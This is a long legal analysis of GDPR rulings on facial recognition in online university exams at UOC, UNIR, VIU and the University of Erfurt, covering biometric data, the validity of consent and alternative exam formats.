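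Under the GDPR, the question is whether refusing leaves a student worse off, and a student who gets no credit for a semester's work clearly is. UOC could say that it wasn't punishing anyone, since it gives the same grade to a student who misses the exam by oversleeping. That matters much less under the GDPR than it might to Nozick, who distinguished warnings from threats partly by the reason for the consequence.

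UOC also argued that the tool had harmed nobody, because students knew how it would use their data and could exercise their data protection rights. APDCAT didn't accept this, pointing to the complaints, the lack of a lawful alternative and the "Not presented" grade. It added that it could find an infringement without proof of harm.

### Why confirming an identity counts as biometric processing

UOC's defence depended on the difference between identifying and authenticating someone. Software identifies a person by comparing their face with many stored faces, and authenticates them by comparing it with one stored face to check that they are who they say they are. UOC only authenticated students, and it argued that Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of biometric data for "uniquely identifying" a person, covers only identification.

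This argument was respectable at the time because UOC could cite a 2012 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities and a 2020 report by Spain's national authority, which had both drawn the same distinction. UOC also complained that it couldn't defend itself properly if different authorities applied different rules.

APDCAT answered that the 2012 opinion was older than the GDPR, which defines biometric data as data that "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification, and that confirming an identity means authenticating someone. Recital 51 mentions authentication alongside identification. APDCAT also argued that software can check whether a face belongs to a particular student only if somebody has already established whose face is on file. It added that it wasn't bound by the national authority's views, and that in any case the 2020 report had itself concluded that face recognition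 in online exams falls under Article 9.

The wording of the definition is the best of these arguments. UOC's reading would also, oddly, have let a university build a face template for every student and escape the stricter rules by comparing each template with one photo at a time. The European Data Protection Board later took the same view as the Catalan authority, according to *Facial Recognition*, a note on the dispute by the law firm LetsLaw. The Board did so in guidelines for law enforcement, but the definition of biometric data is the same for universities.

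Once Article 9 applied, UOC needed an exception to the ban, but it had not claimed one because it believed none was necessary. The authority considered two on its own initiative. Explicit consent failed because students who refused got "Not presented" and, except in a few narrow cases, had no other way to take the exam. The substantial public interest exception failed because Spanish constitutional law requires a statute for processing that limits a fundamental right, and no statute allowed universities to use biometric data in online exams.

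### The contract argument

The authority did not need to go further, but it also examined the two legal bases UOC had claimed. These were performance of a contract, for checking who was sitting the exam, and legitimate interest, for preventing fraud.

UOC reasoned that a student who enrols is buying an online education, that exams are an essential part of it, and that an exam is worthless if the university doesn't know who took it. It also suggested that it might breach its contract with honest students, who expect others not to get degrees by cheating, if it didn't do everything possible to stop fraud.

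Most of this is persuasive, but it only shows that UOC had to check identities somehow. A contract is a lawful basis for processing only if the contract can't reasonably be performed without that processing. The authority applied a test from Spain's Constitutional Court, under which a measure must be suitable, no milder measure can work equally well, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. The authority accepted that face recognition could be suitable for checking identities, but not that it was necessary.

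One of the authority's reasons was weak. It treated the fact that only 31,501 of the 75,024 students had used the tool as evidence that other methods worked, but many of the rest may have had no final exam. A better reason was that UOC had managed to assess students before January 2022. Diari de l'Educació, a Catalan education news site, reported that UOC still held some exams in person while it was leading an EU-funded pilot of remote identity checks. UOC therefore can't fully rely on the defence that, as an online university without exam halls, it took no better option away.

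The most damaging evidence came from UOC itself, which told the authority late in the proceedings that in-person exams and live oral exams could offer the same guarantees as face recognition. If so, it is hard to see how face recognition could be necessary. AEPD, the national authority, recorded that another Spanish online university had promised to replace its face recognition algorithms with manual checks by staff.

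APDCAT's *Resolució del procediment de tutela de drets núm. PT 86/2022* did accept a contract as the legal basis in a less controversial case about UOC. Someone objected to UOC sending their data to the company that prints and distributes its degree certificates. The authority held that they had no right to object because the processing rested on a contract, and the GDPR grants that right only when processing rests on public task or legitimate interest. Its reasoning was slightly strange, because it referred to the contract between UOC and the printer, whereas the GDPR requires one to which the person concerned is a party. Still, a university can hardly issue a certificate without using the graduate's name, whereas it doesn't need to measure a student's face to hold an exam.

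If UOC had won its contract argument in the certificate case, and Article 9 hadn't applied, students would have had neither a right to refuse consent nor a right to object.

APDCAT also rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis. Under the GDPR's preamble, processing data to prevent fraud counts as a legitimate interest only if it is strictly necessary for that purpose. APDCAT found that other methods could achieve the same result, and that the sensitivity of the data and the intrusion into students' private lives outweighed UOC's interest.

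### Knowing about the tool before enrolling

UOC argued that applicants learned how it would check their identity before they signed up, and could enrol elsewhere if they disliked the method. In a later submission, it claimed that a student who signed the enrolment contract had given "express and informed consent" to face recognition. This conflicted with its earlier statement that it wasn't relying on consent because consent might not be freely given.

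Applicants probably also knew little about the use of their biometric data. When UOC later proposed remedies, the first was to add a specific notice about biometric data to the enrolment process, which suggests that there hadn't been one. Anyone who disagreed with the notice would have been unable to finish enrolling.

The authority rejected this proposal. Students already had to accept face recognition to take an exam. The proposal would have required them to accept it to study at UOC at all, still with no alternative. The authority did not think early disclosure could make consent free, even if it made the requirement fairer.

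### Exemptions that students must justify

UOC did not make every student use the tool. Its rules exempted three groups from identity checks by photograph:

- students who were blind or had a severe visual impairment
- students with mental disorders
- students with serious mobility problems

Students with documents proving other special needs or personal circumstances could apply for an adapted exam, and might then sit it without any identity check. UOC also said it would manually check the identity of students who justified a need to avoid face recognition.

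A student with a diagnosed panic disorder and a doctor's letter can apply for an exemption, but one who simply thinks that a university shouldn't measure faces has no evidence of need to submit, because their reason is an objection. UOC might have accepted some objections as needs, but few students were likely to find out, because it had told them by email that registration was essential.

Only some students could therefore avoid registering their face, and their consent might have been free if UOC had asked for it. But a student with a mental disorder had to tell the university about it to keep their face template private, and health data belong to the same specially protected category as biometric data. Some would surely rather register their face than disclose their illness.

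Universities often ask for evidence before they change an exam for a student, usually with good reason. Extra time, for example, could help almost anyone, so giving it to everyone who asked would be unfair to the rest. A manual identity check, however, doesn't help anyone answer the questions. The main reason to limit these checks is the staff time they take, which might be substantial if thousands of students asked for them, but UOC did not base its case on any estimate of that time.

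APDCAT mentioned the exemptions only as narrow exceptions and concluded that students in general had no alternative. That seems right, because the GDPR does not require people to give a reason for refusing consent, so an option they can use only after justifying themselves is not a free choice for everyone. The manual check also weakens UOC's position under Kiener's theory. Like the surgeon in his organ donation case, UOC already had a policy that could have relieved the pressure, and it could have opened that policy to objectors.

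### The alternatives the authority ordered

The official who handled the case for the authority proposed that students be able to choose freely between face recognition and another system that was not "particularly burdensome". UOC would have to tell them clearly that their choice wouldn't affect their assessment.

UOC proposed that, if it couldn't make face recognition a condition of enrolment, it would give objectors either an in-person exam or a live oral exam, and would decide which one on teaching grounds. The authority accepted both formats but insisted that the student choose, since otherwise UOC could send someone who lived far away to an exam hall or make a nervous speaker take an oral exam. The oral exam also couldn't involve biometric identification. APDCAT's *Resolución de procedimiento sancionador núm. PS 41/2022*, the Spanish text of the decision, gave UOC a month to offer this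 choice and to collect explicit consent from students who still preferred face recognition.

The order therefore brought back consent, which both sides had considered impossible. UOC still had the same power over its students, who depended on it for their grades, but they could now refuse and still take an exam.

It is less certain that students could refuse "without detriment", in the words of the GDPR's preamble. An alternative that isn't particularly burdensome can still be a burden, and the authority set no limits on travel, fees or waiting times. Some students would do worse in an oral exam than in a written one, even on the same syllabus, and those who also couldn't travel would have only poor options.

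UOC could have thought of the oral option earlier. Its slides from two months before the first exam with the tool (UOC, 2021) list a live interview alongside face recognition as a way to check identity. They also list the Catalan authority's approval of UOC's online assessment model among the goals.

### The fine and what followed

The final fine was 20,000 euros, as the official had proposed, or about 63 cents for each student examined with the tool. The maximum for this kind of infringement is at least 20 million euros. APDCAT counted in UOC's favour that the university had assessed the tool's risks and hadn't profited from the infringement. It counted against UOC the number of students, the sensitivity of the data, the length of the infringement and three earlier sanctions. UOC asked for a reduction because it had offered to fix the problem, but APDCAT replied that obeying the law is an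 obligation, not a mitigating factor. MLex's *Spanish University fined €650,000 for data protection violations* (2025) reports a much larger fine, which the national authority imposed on another online university in November 2025 over face recognition in exams.

UOC could have appealed to the authority or gone to the administrative courts. No published ruling from either route appears to exist, so no court seems to have tested the authority's reasoning on consent or contract.

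In May 2023 UOC changed its rules to require students to select a method of identity verification before their final exams (UOC, *Comunicació dels principals acords adoptats pel Consell de Direcció*, 2023). Students who select nothing by the deadline still get "Not presented", and the 2025 rules kept this. If one of the methods on offer involves no biometric data, students can choose it to avoid face recognition, and the grade penalises only those who fail to choose. That is much easier to defend than penalising students for refusing face recognition, although UOC could be kinder to those who forget, for example by sending a late reminder or assigning them an oral exam.

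UOC's current rules (2026) make online assessment the norm and allow in-person assessment in specific cases, with teaching staff deciding the type and format of each test. If staff also decide for students who object to face recognition, UOC will have returned to the arrangement the authority rejected. UOC was also rolling out SMOWL, a proctoring product, according to the agenda in its *Acta de la Comisión de Estudios de los EIMT* (2026). The authority's order would cover SMOWL if UOC uses it to recognise faces, but it doesn't entitle students to another exam if UOC uses SMOWL only to film them and flag their behaviour.

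## Two Spanish online universities, one with an in-person exam and one without

Spain's national data protection authority, AEPD, fined the Valencian International University (VIU) 650,000 euros in total for analysing students' faces during online exams. Students had no other way to sit those exams online, so AEPD held that their consent was invalid. The International University of La Rioja (UNIR) filmed students with two cameras, but it had given up facial recognition and let students choose between an online exam and an in-person one. In its *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*, AEPD closed the case without finding any infringement.

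The in-person exam may have helped UNIR, but AEPD did not mention it when giving its reasons.

### AEPD's conditions for consent in 2020

In late April 2020, Spain's university rectors asked the AEPD whether students could consent to facial recognition in online exams. They wanted a quick answer because the exams were about to start. The AEPD replied within two weeks and complained that the rectors had already published two guides on the subject without consulting it. In one of those guides, the universities' data protection officers had advised against facial recognition.

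AEPD did not rule out consent. Under Spanish law, consent alone cannot lift the ban on some sensitive processing, such as processing whose main purpose is to identify someone's religion or ideology, but this restriction does not cover biometric data. AEPD's main concern was that students are not on an equal footing with their university, so it set conditions. Students had to be able to take a comparable assessment without biometric processing, such as the same exam in person. Any other alternative had to match the online exam in length and difficulty, and if it was harder or more burdensome, consent would not be free. A university could never block a student's enrolment or assessment, or impose any other serious disadvantage, because the student refused.

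As worded, this standard is stricter than the one in the Catalan case, which required only that the alternative not be "particularly burdensome". But the AEPD gave the in-person exam as its first example of a comparable alternative and did not discuss travel, which may well be the most burdensome part of the exam for a student at an online university.

The AEPD thought, as the Catalan authority later did, that universities could rely on a substantial public interest instead of consent only if a statute allowed it. It added that the closure of exam halls might strengthen the case for such a statute, but only for particular courses.

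### UNIR drops facial recognition

UNIR used SMOWL, the proctoring product that the Open University of Catalonia was also introducing in 2026. The software's algorithms checked whether the person taking the exam was the one who had registered and shown an identity document.

After several complaints, AEPD wrote to UNIR on 14 May 2021. UNIR defended the system as proportionate and said that no alternative would be equally effective, but offered to stop using it immediately if AEPD disagreed. On 14 June, UNIR sent a certificate confirming that it had switched off facial recognition. AEPD's director still issued a formal warning in July.

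From then on, UNIR's staff themselves compared the photographs. Students still submitted a picture of their face and their identity card when they registered. During the exam, software looked for suspicious objects, and staff reviewed its alerts.

This undermines what UNIR had said in May. It replaced facial recognition within weeks, so it's hard to believe that nothing else would have worked, although UNIR may have accepted a less reliable check. The change also shows that an online university using the same kind of exam as VIU could check identities without measuring faces.

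### The second camera

For the February 2022 exams, UNIR told students to set up a second camera, in addition to their webcam, that showed both hands, their body and the screen. Students used their own device, such as a phone, and scanned a QR code that opened a web page asking for camera access. The page then sent images at regular intervals, software searched them for forbidden objects, and a member of staff checked any alert. Students had to be alone in a closed room. UNIR also recommended that they turn off their antivirus software in case it blocked the monitoring program.

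A student association and eleven other people and groups complained to the AEPD between December 2021 and March 2022. They said that UNIR students who didn't set up the second camera would get a zero in the exam and might lose their coursework marks too. The AEPD neither confirmed nor rejected this. If it was true, UNIR was harsher than the Open University of Catalonia, whose "Not presented" grade has no numerical score.

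The complainants had some good arguments. One pointed out that the enrolment terms mentioned a webcam only for defending a dissertation, so UNIR could hardly claim that students had accepted a second camera when they enrolled. Another sent AEPD a news report that the University of Granada had banned proctoring software in May 2020 and asked students to show their identity cards on a video call instead. AEPD's own staff had told one complainant that monitoring a student's surroundings could intrude on the privacy of everyone living there.

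In a 2017 opinion, which it repeated in 2020 as still applicable, AEPD found that routinely filming exams in classrooms would be disproportionate. It seems odd that it then accepted two cameras in a student's bedroom. This is probably because a classroom already has a human invigilator, so a camera adds little, whereas an unsupervised student at home could easily cheat. If so, AEPD should have asked whether UNIR could supervise students at home in a less intrusive way, for example by live video. Instead it repeated the conclusion of UNIR's own assessment that no less intrusive measure would be equally effective.

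The first version of that assessment that UNIR relied on did not mention the second camera, and UNIR argued that an extra device made no difference to how it treated personal data. AEPD asked for an update in April 2022 and received one in May, three months after the exams. AEPD nevertheless credited UNIR in its decision with updating the assessment before it used the camera. UNIR might have had the newer version all along and sent AEPD the wrong papers, but AEPD gives no date that would show this.

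Not all students objected, and in May 2022 another group wrote to AEPD in support of UNIR. It claimed that the association behind some of the complaints had only about ten supporters, and that most student representatives backed the online exams, which saved students time and the cost of travel and accommodation. The group may have been right about what most students wanted. Its letter also shows that refusing the cameras could be expensive, since a student who went to an exam hall instead would have to pay for travel and perhaps a hotel.

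### An in-person exam that some students couldn't use

UNIR's rector wrote to all students that they could choose between the in-person and the online exam, depending on their circumstances. This makes a zero for refusing the second camera look less coercive, because the student could have avoided both the camera and the zero by taking the exam in person.

This defence works only if students knew about the second camera when they chose, and could still change their minds afterwards. It also depends on where the exam halls were. A student who lived near one had something close to version B in the earlier example, the free exam on campus, while a student several hours away had something closer to version C. The AEPD did not look into any of these points.

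Students at high medical risk may have had no choice. Some complainants said these students could not sit the exam in person and therefore could not freely consent to the online one. In its summary of the complaints, AEPD writes that these students do not have the option of an in-person exam, which might mean that UNIR didn't let them attend. But in its legal reasoning, AEPD writes that they cannot go to one, which sounds more like a consequence of their health.

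The result is much the same under the GDPR, since these students had no alternative they could use. The cause would matter more to Zimmerman, who would distinguish between UNIR closing the exam hall to them and their staying away because of the virus. Either way, UNIR's online exams were meant to prevent infection, so the students who most needed them were least able to refuse the cameras. The Icelandic student whose spouse was a suspected COVID-19 contact had a similar problem.

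AEPD repeated this complaint in its reasoning but never answered it. It didn't have to, because it accepted that UNIR was relying on public task, not consent. So the decision doesn't settle whether an in-person exam that most students can attend makes everyone's consent free.

It probably wouldn't, because a healthy student's option of going to the exam hall doesn't give a classmate with a weak immune system a way to refuse. A university that relied on consent would have to offer that classmate an alternative, such as a live video exam or a separate room. At most universities few students would need this, so the cost should be manageable. But students might have to disclose an illness to get it, as with the Catalan exemptions.

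### The registration screen that asked for consent

In February 2022 UNIR told the AEPD that it no longer needed students' consent because it had stopped using facial recognition. Yet a student who registered for that month's exams had to accept terms that gave consent as the legal basis. The terms also described creating a "biometric model" to check the user's identity. The student sent screenshots to the AEPD.

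UNIR replied that the text was wrong and that it had told SMOWL's supplier to remove the passage about consent. The supplier certified that it had done so and that it was not processing biometric data. The AEPD checked that the certificates were authentic and concluded that the mistake was only in the text.

A supplier's certificate is fairly weak evidence about its software, especially when the supplier's own registration screen contradicts the certificate. AEPD's conclusion would be much better supported if it had tested the software, but it does not report doing so.

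If the AEPD was right, students who clicked "accept" agreed to biometric processing that never happened, on a legal basis that UNIR wasn't using. Their agreement therefore had no legal effect, but they had no way of knowing this. Some may have thought they could withdraw it later. A student who objected to face templates might have given up the online exam even though no template would have been created.

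AEPD found that UNIR gave students complete information when they registered, including the legal basis. This can't be true of the screen in the screenshots, though it may be true of the corrected one. In the Icelandic case, the authority accepted the university's legal basis but still ruled against it for a lack of transparency, and AEPD could have considered doing the same. AEPD also didn't address a complaint that UNIR had not replied to a student's request in early February for access to their personal data.

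### The fine for VIU

VIU also used two cameras, but it kept facial recognition. According to Privacy International, VIU's system continuously captured and analysed students' faces during the exam to verify their identity. It recorded their screens and detected which programs were running, while the second camera scanned the room for other people or forbidden materials. VIU claimed it pseudonymised all the data and deleted it quickly, but conceded that the system posed a high risk to students' rights and freedoms.

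In *Data Protection Authority fines university €750,000 for its use of biometric data* (2026), ANECA, the accreditation agency for Spanish universities, quotes AEPD's reasoning that consent was invalid because "no real and effective alternative was given to students". The software was the only method VIU allowed for online exams.

AEPD had sanctioned VIU by early June 2025, and the full decision probably became available that November. OECD's *AEPD Bans AI-Based Facial Recognition for Online University Exams in Spain* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists articles on the decision from 3 and 4 June in El País, Europa Press and other Spanish media. MLex reported the fine on 21 November and attached the decision.

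Sources also disagree on the total amount. ANECA's headline gives 750,000 euros, but its article lists two fines, of 300,000 and 350,000 euros. These add up to 650,000, the figure MLex reports, so the headline is almost certainly a mistake. The AI-generated summary in the OECD database also wrongly presents "Universitat Internacional Valenciana and VIU" as two universities.

According to MLex, VIU was sanctioned because it had violated the general principles of data processing and had no legal basis for using the data. There may have been a separate fine for each violation. The general principles include collecting no more data than necessary. If that was the principle VIU violated, its system would have been unlawful even if every student had validly consented.

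None of these reports mentions an appeal. Universities have one month to ask AEPD to reconsider a decision, or two months to challenge it in Spain's National High Court. A request for reconsideration could explain the gap between June and November, but that is a guess.

The effect on accreditation may matter more than the fine. ANECA now requires universities to comply with AEPD's criteria when it accredits their degrees, and it has reminded rectors of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Losing the accreditation of a popular degree would surely cost an online university more than 650,000 euros. ANECA's position may also surprise UNIR's students. In 2022, a lecturer told one of them that the agency had approved the second camera.

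### What makes an alternative real and effective

The AEPD's phrase seems to contain two requirements. An alternative is presumably "real" if students can choose it in practice, which excludes one that exists in the regulations but that nobody mentions or organises. It is "effective" if it gives students an exam that counts equally towards the degree. On this reading, UNIR's exam hall was a real alternative for most of its students, but not for those who had to stay at home.

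It is less clear whether the alternative has to be online. AEPD's objection, as ANECA quotes it, was that VIU's software was the only way to take *online* exams. Taken literally, this objection would apply even if VIU had offered in-person exams throughout Spain. AEPD probably didn't mean this, since in 2020 it had named the in-person exam as an acceptable alternative. In the Chambers legal guide *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, Puente Escobar and González Vera (2025) also summarise AEPD's earlier position as allowing facial recognition in online exams only if students could choose to take an in-person exam instead.

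Still, the literal reading has some merit. For students who can't easily travel, an exam in another city may be a poor substitute for the one they signed up for. A test that compares only the exams, and ignores what it takes to get to them, would miss most of the burden that refusal places on these students.

UNIR had already found an alternative that avoids the problem. VIU could have let students who objected to facial recognition sit the same online exam at the same time, and had a member of staff compare their photographs. These students wouldn't have had to travel, take a different type of exam or explain their objection. This would have satisfied even the strictest reading of the AEPD's test for the face template, but it would not have helped students who objected to the cameras.

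### What the two outcomes can't settle

A third case makes the comparison more useful: UNIR's own system before June 2021, when it still used facial recognition.

| | UNIR until June 2021 | UNIR in February 2022 | VIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Yes | No, staff compared photographs | Yes, throughout the exam |
| Second camera | No | Yes | Yes |
| Way to avoid the software | Unclear | In-person exam, reportedly not for students at medical risk | None for online exams |
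| Legal basis | Apparently consent | Public task | None that AEPD accepted |
| Outcome | Warning | Case closed | Fines of 300,000 and 350,000 euros |

We can't tell from the last two columns alone which difference mattered. UNIR had an exam hall, but it also had no facial recognition and did not rely on consent, and those two facts are enough to explain why the AEPD closed the case. Once UNIR stopped processing biometric data, it no longer needed an exception to the GDPR's ban, and whether students could freely refuse was no longer the legal question.

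Neither case shows whether offering an in-person exam makes consent free. That would require a decision about a university that used facial recognition and also let every student choose an exam hall. The VIU case shows only that consent fails when there is no alternative.

The cases in the first and last columns are more alike, since both universities used facial recognition. The most obvious difference between them is that UNIR offered to stop and did so within a month. The AEPD could also be more severe by 2025, because universities had had five years to read its conditions for consent. These explanations are only plausible, and the alternatives UNIR offered in early 2021 may have been different too.

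UNIR in 2022 and VIU both required two cameras and a view of the room, so a student who hated being filmed at home would have found little difference between them. Many people would probably mind the filming more than a face template they never see. But the GDPR's strictest rules apply to the template, so VIU students had a right to a real alternative, while a UNIR student who couldn't travel had to accept the cameras or, if the complainants were right, a zero.

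### How AEPD's position changed

The AEPD has revised its views on biometric data twice since 2020, first on the distinction between identification and authentication. In 2020 it generally treated authentication as outside the GDPR's special rules. It made an exception for online exams because the software checked faces continuously, might analyse other traits such as typing patterns, and could process an impostor's face.

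In November 2023 AEPD took a stricter position in a guide to biometric attendance monitoring. According to the law firm ECIJA (2024), AEPD confirmed in its first decision after the guide that the special rules for biometric data cover both identification and authentication. This made little difference to exams, but universities could no longer use the Open University of Catalonia's argument.

The change in AEPD's approach to consent was potentially more important. According to Puente Escobar and González Vera, before the guide a company or university could rely on consent if people had an alternative without biometric processing and the processing was proportionate. AEPD then became stricter. Chambers reports that it fined a gym 27,000 euros in May 2024 for making biometric entry compulsory, which is consistent with the older criteria. But AEPD also acted against football clubs whose stadium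 systems relied on fans' consent. Chambers also finds a clear discrepancy between AEPD and the European Data Protection Board, which would accept consent to facial recognition under certain conditions, including that the system is faster than having staff check people's identity.

Under the stricter approach, a university must offer an alternative for consent to be free, but if the alternative works, a regulator can argue that facial recognition was never necessary. The Catalan authority came close to this argument when it used the university's own praise for oral and in-person exams as evidence against it, although it still allowed facial recognition for students who freely chose it.

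The AEPD relaxed its position on 3 December 2026 in a new guide to biometric systems that control physical access. According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), a biometric system is no longer considered unnecessary just because another method exists, such as a card or a code. The organisation must check whether a less intrusive method would be equally effective. Explicit consent can be valid if it is truly free. Having a real alternative is especially important for this, though the alternative need not be identical.

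A university could use this to defend using facial recognition alongside a manual check, but it would have to explain why the manual check is good enough for students who object and not for everyone. The obvious reason is that a few employees can compare the photographs of fifty students much more easily than those of fifty thousand. That seems reasonable if the university has calculated how many students its staff could check.

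The guide is not about exams, though, and may not apply to them. AEPD considers that in some sectors consent is not enough and parliament needs to legislate. Exams may be one such sector, because Privacy International reports that AEPD, in the VIU case, called for specific regulation before universities use facial recognition to supervise students. A separate guide to data protection in education, which AEPD (2026) announced three days earlier, has new material on biometric data and AI but deals mainly with schools.

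It is also unclear how much worse an alternative can be before it no longer counts as a real one. In 2020 AEPD wanted the alternative to match the original exam in length and difficulty. An alternative that "need not be identical" could differ more than that, and might be an oral exam instead of a written one. For employees, however, AEPD (2026) insists on an alternative without burdens or penalties. Students depend on their university for grades much as employees depend on their employer for wages, so the employment standard seems the better model for exams. By that standard, a university that sends students who object to a distant exam hall should at least pay for their travel.

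## The University of Erfurt and consent inferred from choosing a remote exam

Consent was invalid in the Spanish cases because students had no acceptable way to refuse, but a student at the University of Erfurt, a public university in the German state of Thuringia, had never consented at all. During the pandemic she sat 12 remote exams, some of them practice exams, while software compared her face with a stored picture. The university argued that she had agreed to this by choosing the remote exam and taking part in it. On 17 November 2025 the state's higher regional court, the Thüringer Oberlandesgericht, rejected that argument in case 3 U 885/24 and awarded her 200 euros.

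### The five options

In June 2020 the university adopted special exam rules for the pandemic and asked students to choose one of five options:

1. Sit the exam off campus, for students with a suitable computer, a webcam and an internet connection.
2. Sit it on their own computer in the university's exam rooms, for students with no internet connection or a poor one.
3. Sit it on their own computer under supervision on campus, for students without a suitable webcam.
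4. Sit it on a university computer, for students without the necessary equipment.
5. Withdraw from the electronic exam and take the ordinary one as soon as infection control rules allowed it, for students who didn't want an electronic exam.

To choose option 2, 3 or 4, students had to declare that they lacked something. A student with a good laptop, a webcam and a reliable connection couldn't truthfully choose any of them. The student who sued said this was her situation, so she could either accept the remote exam or withdraw.

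University of Erfurt's *Software-supported monitoring for electronic remote exams* (2024) lists a supervised on-campus exam without a webcam as one of three options and mentions no conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the wording students saw in 2020. When the university announced the software, it promised only a limited number of exams for students with poor connections or little equipment. Staff may have made exceptions for students who asked, but a student who had read the five options had little reason to ask.

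### Waiting as the price of refusal

A well-equipped student could therefore avoid the software only by choosing option 5, which meant a delay. In June 2020 nobody knew when ordinary exams would resume. The university also held its exams online the following winter, so a student who withdrew in the summer might have had to wait a year. This student was taking a master's degree in primary school teaching, which she completed between 2020 and 2022, and such a delay could have postponed her first teaching job.

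Option 5 involved a wait with no fixed end, which makes it hard to plan a degree or a job application. Unlike version C of the earlier example, it involved no fee or distant exam hall. The wait still looks like a detriment under the GDPR, though the court did not rule on this.

The pandemic had stopped the university's ordinary exams, so it had a better excuse than most. On Zimmerman's theory, it had not taken the better option away from students. But on Kiener's theory, what matters is whether it could have made room for a few objectors. It probably could have, since it was already supervising some exams on campus and later said that only a few students had used these places or postponed.

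Another German university, Universität Bayreuth, gave all students a choice between a remote exam in the same software, WISEflow, and an identical in-person exam at the same time, according to its *Evaluationsgestützte Weiterentwicklung von Fernklausuren* (2022). Bayreuth wrote this nearly two years after Erfurt's first online exams, when such a choice may have been easier to organise. Supervision by a person over live video was another possibility. Hochschule Schmalkalden's *Übersicht Thüringen*, an overview of exam rules in Thuringia, lists it among the measures that universities may use without consent.

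### A match of 99 per cent

On 9 July 2020, WISEflow, software from the Danish company UNIwise, took a reference picture of the student and measured how certain points on her face related to each other. During exams, her webcam photographed her at irregular intervals, and Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, compared each photograph with the reference picture.

If the match fell below 99 per cent, the software alerted the examiner, who was supposed to let the student explain and then decide whether to begin proceedings for cheating. This never happened to her. She also had to install Respondus' LockDown Browser, but the court found no data protection breach there, because she hadn't shown that anyone had used it to read other data on her laptop.

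The court readily decided that the face comparison involved biometric data, because it served to confirm who she was. The university therefore needed an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, and the court first considered explicit consent.

### Why choosing the remote exam wasn't consent

The court held that choosing option 1 was neither explicit nor implied consent to the processing of biometric data. This seems right from the wording alone, since none of the five options mentioned face recognition. A student who chose the first option told the university only that she had the equipment and would sit the exam somewhere else.

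The university had a somewhat better argument based on the student's later conduct. She posed for a reference picture and then sat one exam after another, so she must have had some idea what the picture was for. The court accepted that she might have suspected face recognition, but held that tolerating the procedure was not consent to the specific processing of her data.

Even if her conduct had implied consent, that would not have been enough, because Article 9 requires explicit consent. The court said the university should have told her specifically that the software would process her biometric data, and obtained a declaration from her that referred to this processing. The university pointed out that she could have asked its advisers how the exams worked, but the court held that this was no substitute for a declaration.

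The strictness is useful because people go along with procedures for many reasons. A student who sits still for a photograph may be happy with face recognition, may not have thought about it, or may hate it but want her degree, and an examiner watching her can't tell which. An express declaration doesn't show that she is happy either, but it at least shows that she was asked.

The university also argued that she had made her biometric data public by posting photographs on Instagram since 2015. Article 9 has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The court replied that she had published pictures from which others could extract biometric data, not the biometric data itself. Otherwise, almost anyone with a public profile picture would lose the protection of Article 9 for their face.

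### Alternatives that hurt the university's defence

The university's remaining defence was substantial public interest. The court accepted some public interest in keeping exams going during the pandemic, but held that this did not require the university to process biometric data without explicit consent, particularly since there were other ways to hold exams.

The university cited its campus exams to show that the student had freely chosen the remote exam, but the court used the existence of other exam formats to show that face recognition had not been necessary. The Open University of Catalonia had the same problem.

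The court didn't say which other formats it meant, or whether this student could have used them. That hardly matters for the public interest defence, because if the university could examine students in a supervised room without webcams, it had a workable method that didn't measure faces. But free consent depends on whether the student who is asked for it can use that room, so the court's remark about other formats doesn't show that she had a real choice.

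### What the press reported

The court decided that the student had given no explicit consent, so it did not need to decide whether such consent would have been free. *OLG Ruling*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, reported that an important reason for the ruling was that students "generally had no real choice" if they wanted to continue their studies, but the judgment contains no such finding.

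The legal commentary in DFN (2026), published by the association that runs Germany's research network, reads the judgment the same way. It attributes the missing consent to a lack of specific information and of a clear declaration, and doesn't mention pressure. Köcher's slides for the same association, *Proctoring il legal?* (2026), also explain the ruling without mentioning a lack of choice.

heise online may have relied on the student's arguments, or on a remark by the Erfurt Regional Court, which had dismissed her claim in October 2024. The lower court had observed that a certain imbalance of power made it harder for her to avoid the online exam. The higher court repeated this only when summarising the earlier decision. The remark also concerned a separate claim for a serious violation of her personality rights, which the lower court rejected. In its view, the university had used online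 exams to help students finish on time and not for its own advantage. Whether unequal power can defeat consent on its own was not decided by either court.

heise online also reported that the court considered the transfer of biometric data to Amazon clearly unlawful. In fact, the court found it unproven that any data had reached Amazon's parent company in the United States. It did think that the university had probably broken the GDPR's rules on contracts with its suppliers, because it hadn't produced those contracts, but it awarded nothing extra for this.

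If the court had found that students had no real choice, other universities offering the same options as Erfurt would have had to change them. As it is, a university could conclude from the judgment that it only needs a better consent form.

### Consent as the fourth justification

According to the student, the university changed its legal basis several times. Its privacy notice cited substantial public interest together with the state's higher education law. In its defence to the lawsuit, the university relied on the state's data protection law instead. It later argued that she had made the data public, and then relied on consent. It also gave three different retention periods for the pictures: six months, none after the comparison, and 80 days.

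Consent is a poor argument for a university to add late in a court case, although lawyers often reasonably offer several arguments in case one fails. Consent depends on what the student understood at the time. If the university stated in its privacy notice that it was relying on the public interest, the notice gave her no reason to think that it needed her permission or that she could withhold it. The European Data Protection Board requires universities to choose their legal basis before collecting data, which prevents this confusion.

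The university said it had assessed the risks beforehand and agreed the assessment with Thuringia's data protection commissioner, who later found the processing compliant. This may explain the university's confidence, but it didn't persuade the court.

### Damages for fear of a false alarm

The student asked for at least 1,000 euros. She said she had constantly feared during the exams that moving her head would push the match below the threshold and make the examiner suspect her of cheating.

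The lower court had left open whether the face comparison was lawful, because it thought the student hadn't proved any harm. It believed she would have had the same worry under ordinary video supervision, and noted that she had not tried to find out how the monitoring worked. The higher court disagreed, reasoning that a person watching a video investigates only after seeing something suspicious, whereas here software could start the investigation, and students could feel at the mercy of the technology.

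Each court had a point. The student had also said she was afraid to look out of the window, which a human invigilator might find suspicious too. But a human invigilator wouldn't doubt her identity because she had tilted her head. The higher court was right to attribute her fear of being doubted for that to the face comparison, even if it was only part of her stress.

The court awarded the student 200 euros because it considered the harm fairly minor. It reasoned that she was afraid only during the exams, that an alert would have led only to a review, and that she had probably got used to the software after several exams without an alert. The last reason is a guess, and some students may become more anxious about exams as they near the end of a degree.

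The higher court refused to award anything for loss of control over her biometric data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that such a loss can itself be a compensable harm, but the higher court thought she had already lost control by publicly posting pictures of her face for years. This reasoning is harsh because most students have posted photographs of themselves and so would be unable to claim for this kind of harm, although they could still claim for anxiety.

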